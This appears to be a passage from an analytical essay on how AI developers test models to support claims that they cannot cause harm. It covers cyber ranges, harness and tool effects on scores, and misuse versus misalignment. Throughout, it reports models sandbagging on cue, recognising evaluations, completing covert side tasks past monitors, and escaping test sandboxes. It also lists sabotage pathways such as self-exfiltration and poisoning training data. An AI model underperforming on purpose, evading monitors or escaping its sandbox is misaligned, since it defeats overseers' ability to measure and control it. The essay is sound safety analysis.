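The proxy tasks are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a target computer system. One set tests whether the AI system can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this by experiment, but warn that volunteers may not have the motivation or practical constraints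 of real attackers.

The developer then tests the system in more than one way. People may use it through a chat window, or it may attempt the exercises as an *agent*, a program that takes a series of actions by itself. Both tests matter because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker using a chat window. If every score stays below the apprentice's threshold and the elicitation was adequate, the results support the claim about the proxy tasks, which supports the claim about the risk model.

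Goemans and colleagues use the term *defeater* for a reason a claim may be unsupported despite the evidence for it. They identify defeaters throughout the argument.

| Part of the argument | What the developer claims | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Monitoring and an emergency plan will keep the risk acceptable | Harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond; monitoring may miss uses of an open model; the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product |
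| Risk models | The list covers the relevant conventional attacks | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | Low scores mean that the system gives a non-expert no dangerous help | Evaluators may choose tasks on which the system does badly; combined scores may not reflect how skills interact |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out the system's abilities | Other people may keep better techniques private; a state may have better training data |
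| Deliberate underperformance | The system was not hiding its abilities | Fine-tuning may fail to recover a hidden skill, or the system's abilities may have jumped suddenly |

How much elicitation is adequate depends on the attacker in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the attackers are unsophisticated. In the most demanding cases, they expect testers to give the model tools, build agents with it, fine-tune it, and continue until further work brings little improvement. But unskilled attackers can download an agent that someone more skilled has built, so limited elicitation may underestimate what they can do.

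Any such argument becomes weaker with each premise it needs. If it has ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, though a wide margin may make up for the error. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities.

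### Models that underperform on purpose

If a model deliberately underperformed on a test, which is called *sandbagging*, it would undermine an inability claim even if the testers did everything else well. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but later experiments make that view harder to accept.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, then instructed the models to hit particular target scores and compared the results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to the target-score prompts. A low score on request shows that a model can control its score, but not that it would lower it without being asked.

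*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence closer to the case that worries evaluators, because its models had no special training in deception. They underperformed in response to cues in the prompt about the evaluation's consequences. On coding tasks, however, they stated an intention to underperform in their written reasoning but then produced code that worked. The paper's explanation is that code has to be valid and run, which leaves less room for the intention to affect the output. Sandbagging may therefore be less of a problem for tests that require a working program than for multiple-choice questions, at least for these models.

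*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to detect deliberate underperformance. The experimenters give a model harmless questions, sometimes alone and sometimes under a heading that presents them as part of a fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". They also tell the model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that its developer would modify it if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test. The questions require the same ability with or without the heading, so inability can't explain a lower score when the heading is present. Because the experimenters give the model a motive to underperform, the method can't show how often models would develop one on their own.

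Other methods look for signs of sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that distinguishes sandbagging from real inability using only the sequence of rewards a system obtains. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of several versions of the model and had another Claude model grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or thoughts of either. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's view that a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, but he doubts that developers should count on this remaining true.

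The problem is worse when models recognise tests, because a model can only adjust its behaviour to a test if it can tell that it is in one. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Suspicion isn't sandbagging, but Anthropic accepts that it makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

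### Inability to act unnoticed

Developers also make inability claims about harm that a model might cause by itself. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an argument of this kind based on tests of stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to reason about oneself and one's circumstances). A model that lacks these abilities would struggle to pursue a harmful aim without anyone noticing.

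Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. To test for them, Anthropic gives a model an ordinary job and a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, while an automated monitor watches. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. On one test with the reasoning hidden from the monitor, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, succeeded 6% of the time.

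A model that succeeds in about half its attempts is able to do the task. Anthropic points out that its monitors read the reasoning in practice, but this supports a claim about control rather than inability. That claim would fail if the reasoning became unavailable or misleading. Even Haiku's 6% success rate does not measure ability alone, because the model often declined to try. If it declined half the time, for example, its success rate among real attempts would be 12%.

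Another Anthropic test shows how much such results can depend on propensity. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox* (a closed-off computer environment), and that most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model at cybersecurity engineering, so the decline is very unlikely to mean that its models have become worse at escaping.

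Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists several limitations of its case, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

### Inability claims in late 2026

Developers have already stopped relying on some inability claims. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out the model giving dangerous help with weapons, so Anthropic deployed it with stronger safeguards. The company's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the development of new ones.

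As a precaution, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. It does not treat the model as having reached CB-2. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It no longer claims that the models fall below CB-1, but it doesn't claim to have proved that they reach it.

Anthropic still argues from inability on CB-2. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made errors that users without expertise in the field failed to notice. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot substitute for scarce human experts. These errors would protect the public less against a team whose members could spot them.

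Whether such a team matters depends on how Anthropic words its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold once referred to assistance for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To reach it under the newer wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but errors that a competent team could correct are now better evidence of inability than they were under the old wording. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 placed that model below CB-2 but acknowledged that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

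Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card on a trial in which teams used the model for research tasks. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the sixteen participants on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

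The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic acknowledges did not necessarily reflect the model's own ability, so the trial may have underestimated what the model could do with better software. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what result would have changed that conclusion. Without knowing this, outsiders can't tell how wide the margin of safety is.

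He also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that using Mythos 5.2 internally does not double the pace of its AI research. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which extends above the threshold of 2. The day after it released the model, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy counts either observed or expected acceleration, so evidence that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold would not have ruled out meeting it.

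## What does a failed test show when the model was denied tools?

Suppose the office assistant's engineers ask it for two hundred false invoices in a chat window with no tools, and none of them would deceive a customer. The firm then releases the assistant with a search tool that opens the finance director's old letters. The engineers have only measured how well the model writes without samples like these.

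How much the engineers' result shows depends on which tools the model had in the test and which it has in deployment. *Tools* here means anything the harness can give a model, including software that runs code, documents to search, feedback on earlier attempts and a memory of its own reasoning. The table shows which conclusions a failed test supports, assuming the testers otherwise got the model's best performance.

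| | Deployment without tools | Deployment with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Test without tools** | The model is unlikely to do the task in this deployment; the failure is no guide to what would happen if somebody added tools | The failure is almost no evidence of safety, because the deployment supplies what the testers withheld |
| **Test with tools** | The model is unlikely to do the task, and should stay unable to if somebody later adds the tools tested | The model is unlikely to do the task if the tools in the test were at least as good as those in the deployment |

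Testing a model without tools and then deploying it with them is dangerous because the score, even if it is accurate, measures a version of the product that nobody will use.

If neither the test nor the deployment includes tools, the failure supports only the claim that the model "cannot" do the task in Austin's all-in sense, meaning that it lacks the ability, the opportunity, or both. That claim is enough for the deployment as long as nobody adds a tool.

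Testing a model with tools gives a more durable result than testing it without them, even if it will be deployed without them. This assumes that extra tools never make a model worse, which isn't always true. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) recommends varying a model's affordances from minimal to maximal during testing. If the model itself stays the same, differences in its score show how much the score depends on those affordances.

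### Project Naptime

In 2024, two groups of researchers gave the same security tests to the same models with different tools. The first group, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, generated small programs containing known flaws and asked models for inputs that would exploit them (*CYBERSECEVAL 2*, 2024). Most models did not fully solve the tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that more research was needed before language models could produce such attacks by themselves, although they thought the ability might grow with general coding skill. They added that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

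Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated some of the tests. They objected that Meta's format was unrealistically difficult because the model had to give a single answer without first writing out its reasoning or trying anything. Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason, gave it the kind of software human researchers use, and automatically checked its answers. These are their results for one group of tests, where 1.00 is a perfect score and a partial solution earns half marks.

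| Model | Meta's format, one attempt | Meta's format, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand claimed an improvement of up to twenty times, comparing the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo with a Naptime score of 1.00 that took several attempts. When the number of attempts was the same, Naptime raised the model's score from 0.02 to 0.71 with one attempt and from 0.20 to 1.00 with twenty. Extra attempts therefore explain little of the gain, especially since every success in Meta's format was only partial.

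Glazunov and Brand simultaneously introduced the tools, the feedback and the room to reason, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Researchers would need an *ablation* study, which removes one component at a time, to separate their effects.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools, so the tools were not solving the problems by themselves. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to use several tools correctly in sequence, which smaller models struggle to do. With twenty attempts in Meta's format, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but with Naptime it did far better. A developer who used Meta's format to decide which of the two needed stronger safeguards would have chosen the wrong model.

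Even a failure with tools may not show inability. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in twenty attempts with Naptime, but its score rose to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining what the task required.

The second group of tests asked models to make a program crash, and tools mattered less here. Glazunov and Brand first made crashes easier to detect, which doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32 without giving the model any help. Naptime's tools then raised it only to 0.36, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 0.28 to 0.26 with them. That drop could be chance, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a model which fails with complicated tools would also fail with simpler ones. With twenty attempts, the tools clearly helped both models, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.42 to 0.76. Some of that success came from an easy solution that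 Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, those scores fell to 0.32 and 0.55.

Meta's practical conclusion still partly held. Glazunov and Brand thought substantial progress was still needed before such systems could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Every test contained a flaw and a known way to reach it, whereas much of a researcher's job is finding the right place to look.

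In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite Naptime to argue that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out all of its abilities. If they are right, a failed test cannot by itself prove inability, however good the tools.

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model can still make the more limited claim that it fails even with any tools a particular kind of attacker could realistically provide. Barnett and Thiergart accept that skilled enough testers could in principle support this claim for misuse, but think current evaluations fall short. They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, since such a model might use abilities its testers never found.

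### Does the gap belong to the model or its equipment?

More recent comparisons have changed a model's memory instead of its software tools. They use ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out. A player's score depends on whether it solves the games and how many actions it takes compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The same model scored 38.3% with two settings switched on, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long record. With these settings, the model also produced about a sixth as much text.

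OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and it reports only the combined effect of the two settings. Its complaint is still reasonable, because it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. The official test therefore measured the model without the memory it already had in those products.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published results for a newer OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

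These two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. At the low setting, they are 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of about 80 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

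ARC Prize has a case for attributing the gap to the model. The Standard harness provides all the information a player needs to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. On this view, Astra's lower score shows a real weakness in taking notes.

One can also argue that the failure was due to the equipment. The Provider Adapter only gives the model better access to its own earlier work, and doesn't tell it the rules of any game. That makes it more like a pianist's piano than the calculator that makes up for GPT-4's poor arithmetic. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model with an ability needs to succeed reliably only under some background conditions, so Astra is able to play these games.

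The model also explains part of the difference. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing only the model added about 55 points. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra's scores with a similar memory. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake.

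A developer making an inability claim doesn't have to settle which of them caused the gain, because the claim has to hold in any realistic setting, including one with memory features the developer already sells. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models might rely less on the software around them, though they called this very uncertain. Two years later, that software still made a large difference to a leading model, at least on ARC-AGI-3. The 36-point gap is wider than the 29-point margin by which Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for replacing research staff. The tests are too different for this to show that Anthropic's margin is inadequate, but it does show that a harness can change a score by that much.

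ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run its own code. Astra wrote small programs for individual games, including a maze solver. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it had tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is sensible when comparing a model with people, but Astra made many of these tools itself. If a dangerous task needs a tool of that kind, a deployment only has to give the model somewhere to run code.

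### Simulated networks without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, equips models generously when it measures how well they can attack computer systems. It runs these tests on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

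AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. With only ten attempts per model, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be chance.

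AISI gave Mythos Preview a good deal of help on its ranges. It told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the model did not have to break in from outside. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model worked through a standard agent with a set of security software, and compaction helped it through long attempts. It also had a very large computing budget, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that scores on AISI's ranges keep rising with the budget.

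But the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and that it is uncertain whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The lack of defenders makes a failure more informative, because a model that can't get through an undefended network, even with good tools, is unlikely to get through a defended one. Once models start to succeed, the range can no longer support a claim of inability, and it can't show how dangerous they would be to a well-protected company either. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that tests may soon need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though these tests are much more complex and expensive to run. AISI announced in May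 that it was adding active defences. As of 26 October 2026, no title on AISI's list of posts announced results from a defended range.

Adding defenders will make failures harder to interpret. If a defender notices the attack and disconnects the model, the failure shows that the defenders were good enough on that occasion. The model might still succeed against a company with fewer staff on duty.

A model can also fail a test before reaching the part that requires the skill in question. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. The following month, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

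### When a success overstates the risk

Conversely, a success with generous tools doesn't measure the risk from a deployment without them. Mythos Preview's results are strong evidence of competence, but they don't show that a customer could use the model to attack a company through a chat window with no network connection, since the model would lack the access it had on the range.

AISI's test conditions differ from public products in other ways. Its standard cyber tests allow internet access and run with the developers' misuse filters switched off, because AISI wants to find the most a model can do. AISI says these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses the models. Estimating the risk from a public product therefore requires separate evidence about its filters and any limits on its internet access.

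Success on a test may also fail to show the skill the testers meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test has shown a skill, but perhaps not one that would work against a real company.

Overstating a risk usually does less harm than missing one. A developer who overstates a risk might restrict a harmless product or delay its release, whereas one who treats a failed test without tools as evidence of safety might release a dangerous product. This is a good reason to test with generous tools first, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often a product without tools would cause harm.

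### What a test report has to say about tools

Saying only that a model failed a test is too vague to support a claim that it is unable to do the task. Readers need to know which tools the model had, what they let it access and do, how much of its earlier work it could remember, what instructions it received, how many attempts it had, and how much time and computing power it could use. Carro and colleagues would count most of these details as operational context. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes what each of its two harnesses preserves, so readers can tell that Astra's two scores come from different conditions.

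The report should also explain how the testers chose the harness. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models from different companies fairly, so it gives every model the same minimal interface. To support an inability claim, testers should use the harness that best suits the model, even if that makes comparison with other models harder.

A list of tools isn't enough, because a model may have had a tool that was broken or that it couldn't use. The testers can check this by giving the model easier tasks that require the same tools. If it fails those too, the tools or the instructions may be at fault. The testers should also report where the model got stuck, as AISI did for Cooling Tower, since a failure at the first stage reveals little about the later ones.

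It also helps to report the same model's score with fewer tools. If the score rises steeply when testers add tools, better tools might well raise it further. A flat score is more reassuring, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's result shows that one missing sentence can keep a score low.

The test report also has to describe the test environment, including any defenders, the model's initial access and whether safeguards were on, because a refusal or a blocked request could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of skill. The reader can then compare these conditions with the best-equipped realistic deployment, which may be better equipped than the product on sale today.

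The office assistant's engineers could accurately report that the model produced no convincing invoice in two hundred attempts when it worked in a chat window and had no genuine invoices to imitate. To claim that the model is unable to produce one, they would need the same result when it had access to the archive and could revise its drafts after criticism.

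## Whose opportunity matters, the user's or the model's?

A claim that someone lacks the opportunity to cause harm is incomplete unless it identifies who that is. When a dishonest employee asks the office assistant for a false invoice, the employee is the agent and the assistant is one of the employee's tools, but the assistant is the agent if it sends a false invoice that nobody asked for. The lack of a mail connector limits the assistant's opportunity more than the employee's.

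The employee's case is *misuse*, harm that a person causes with a model's help. The assistant's case is *misalignment*, harm that follows from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, because bad people and bad AI systems call for different safeguards. It defines misalignment as a system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent. This definition is broad enough to include a model that has an instinctive bias or one that doesn't try to hide what it is doing.

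Shah and colleagues aim to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors from getting enough access to dangerous capabilities, for instance by restricting a model to vetted users. They address misalignment first by trying to train the model well. In case that fails, they borrow an idea from computer security and treat the model as an "untrusted insider" whose access to systems the developer has to control.

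### What a person needs and what a model needs

Someone who wants to use a chatbot to make a biological weapon also needs money, materials, a laboratory, other software, and enough skill to follow the instructions. A developer could argue that the person lacks any one of these, but most depend on the attacker, not the product. A well-funded group will have a laboratory that a student working alone may lack. Goemans and colleagues specify an attacker in their risk models partly for this reason.

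The model's competence is also one of the user's means, because it can make up for skill the user lacks. In a misuse argument, an inability claim therefore covers only one of the user's tools, and the developer has to ask how much that tool adds. The office assistant might write perfect false invoices and still add little to the danger from an employee who already writes them perfectly.

A model acting alone has different needs. To defraud customers without a dishonest employee, the office assistant would need a channel to them, such as the mail server, and credentials that the server accepts. It would also need enough time before anyone noticed, and a memory if its plan ran over several conversations.

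### One chatbot, two risks

Removing a chatbot's web access slows a malicious user only slightly, because the user can paste in the pages the chatbot needs and copy its answers to wherever they will do harm. It restricts a model acting alone much more, since the model can no longer look up a target, open a webmail account or send a message to anyone outside the conversation.

Removing a model's web access can slow a user down significantly when a harm takes many steps, because the user must carry out each step by hand. An employee who needs two minutes to copy and send each false invoice would take about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, to send ten thousand. An attack on a computer network may require hundreds of commands, each depending on the result of the last, and copying them all by hand would be slow. Removing web access is least useful against misuse that needs only one good piece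 of text.

The company could instead keep the web access and admit only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This would exclude many people who would misuse the chatbot, but it wouldn't restrict a model acting alone, which still has web access whoever the user is. It could even increase the risk from the model's own actions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers to receive Claude Mythos 5. These users have little reason to attack a power station, but they are more likely than most people to connect a model to the computers that run one.

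| Restriction | Protection against a person misusing the model | Protection against a model acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | Little, unless the harm needs many quick steps | Much, if the model has no other channel |
| Vetted users only | Much, unless a vetted user is dishonest or lends out an account | Little, and vetted users may connect the model to more valuable systems |
| Filters on dangerous subjects | Much, until someone finds a way round them | Little, unless the model's plan involves those subjects |
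| No memory between conversations | Little, because the user can keep notes | Much against long plans, unless the model can save files |
| Limited credentials for the model | Little, if the user has better ones | Much, if the model cannot obtain others |
| User approves every action | None, because the malicious user will approve | Much, if the user understands the action |
| Monitoring | Some, if the developer can close the account in time | Some, if somebody can stop or reverse the action in time |
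| Security for the model's parameters | Much, because a thief could run a copy without the other restrictions | Much, because a model that copied itself out could escape them too |

A restriction can fail to protect against one of the risks because of who operates it. For example, if a colleague in another department had to approve each message, approval would also protect the firm against the dishonest employee.

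Changes to the model itself can also affect the two risks differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the danger of misuse, they recommend robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance.

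### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has published several arguments about the harm its models could do by themselves inside organisations that rely on them. It asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the risk from internal and external use was "very low but not negligible".

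Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. It excluded cases in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role, so the argument is about the model's opportunities and not a malicious user's. It considered eight pathways to catastrophe:

- doing poor work across safety research in general
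- sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research
- planting flaws in code that later models could exploit
- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying a model's parameters to an outside server and operating from there
- running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- influencing decisions in major governments

The first six mainly concern Anthropic. Anthropic expects its models to receive many of their most powerful affordances inside the company first, where large amounts of computing power are also easier to access.

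Very little of Anthropic's case depends on the model lacking affordances. Anthropic counts a lack of propensity as a strong reason for confidence on three pathways and a moderate one on the other five. It counts monitoring and related safeguards as a moderate reason on five pathways and a weak one on three. Its summary lists limited affordances for only one pathway, influence over governments, and rates them as a moderate reason. Anthropic expects that typical major governments "would make more limited and restricted use of our models than Anthropic does".

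Anthropic doesn't impose that limit. It relies on governments being slow to adopt new technology and on AI models lacking a reputation for high reliability. It accepts that the claim would be in doubt if credible evidence showed that a major government using Claude relied on any language model in a way that let the model heavily influence important decisions.

Some of the reasons Anthropic rates as weak also concern opportunity. On general sabotage of safety research, it says people still frequently take part in and review every critical part of the work. It estimates that selective poor performance would be unlikely to make a particular experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. On sabotage at other AI developers, it notes that its terms of service forbid customers to use its tools to develop competing frontier models. These terms concern permission in the loose sense, since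 a customer who ignored them could still give the model the work. Anthropic thinks the terms would probably prevent large, long-running deployments of this kind, but says privacy limits how well it can enforce them.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found "several subclaims which are weak without more analysis and experimentation". METR also said that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without major incidents. That record is better evidence about some pathways than others. Most members of the public cannot give Claude access to Anthropic's training data or research code, so it provides little evidence about what the model would do with that access.

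By April, Anthropic staff were extensively using a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an autonomous agent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that the model lacks permission to manage access controls but has the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways. The update adds that "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways". It therefore separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security.

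The April assessment covers only the six internal pathways. Anthropic left out those based on external use because only a small set of outside customers had access to the model. Restricting access is usually a measure against misuse, but here it also reduces the risk from misalignment by giving the model fewer places to act. The size of that reduction depends on who the customers are. If they included a major government or another AI developer, that would be a reason to reconsider one of the omitted pathways, even if the set were small.

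A model withheld from outsiders can still have opportunities inside the company. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, according to its August risk report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider would have to steal the model or get an employee's help to misuse it. But if Anthropic's staff give it code to write and systems to run, it has whatever opportunities that work provides. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. He thinks it should next time.

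### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their parameters are identical, so they have the same narrow abilities in Vihvelin's sense. Fable 5.1 is available to the public with safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. At launch, only certain organisations in the United States had direct access, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

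Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ in what their users have the opportunity to do, so Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to see what an ordinary user would experience. A low score for Fable 5.1 could reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

Ordinary users have access to some of the model's skill in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Any customer with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. These customers can benefit from Mythos 5.1 without being able to give it arbitrary instructions.

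Axios reports that a safeguard on the earlier Fable 5 redirected certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which wasn't capable enough to complete them. The argument that a malicious user lacked the opportunity to use Fable 5's dangerous skills therefore relied partly on Opus 4.8's inability to complete those requests. Checking that argument would have required testing both Opus 4.8 and the system that redirected the requests.

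The safeguards that separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 target misuse. For misalignment, Anthropic gives a single assessment, that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. A misaligned model might be able to plant a flaw in a customer's software without discussing biology or attacking a network, so the extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 might not affect it.

Anthropic's argument depends on how closely someone watches the model. On LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities, Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had since replaced its monitoring model, Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had succeeded in up to 15% of attempts against the old monitor. Against the new one, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% of attempts when it reasoned before acting, so the better monitor offset its gain in covert skill. When it did not reason first,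 it succeeded in 22%, and the monitor offset only part of the gain.

### When the user's means become the model's

Some cases don't fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment. A well-meaning employee might give the office assistant her credentials and access to her mail account so that it can answer routine questions while she is on holiday. If the engineers listed only the access the product came with, their list is now out of date, even though neither they nor the supplier changed anything.

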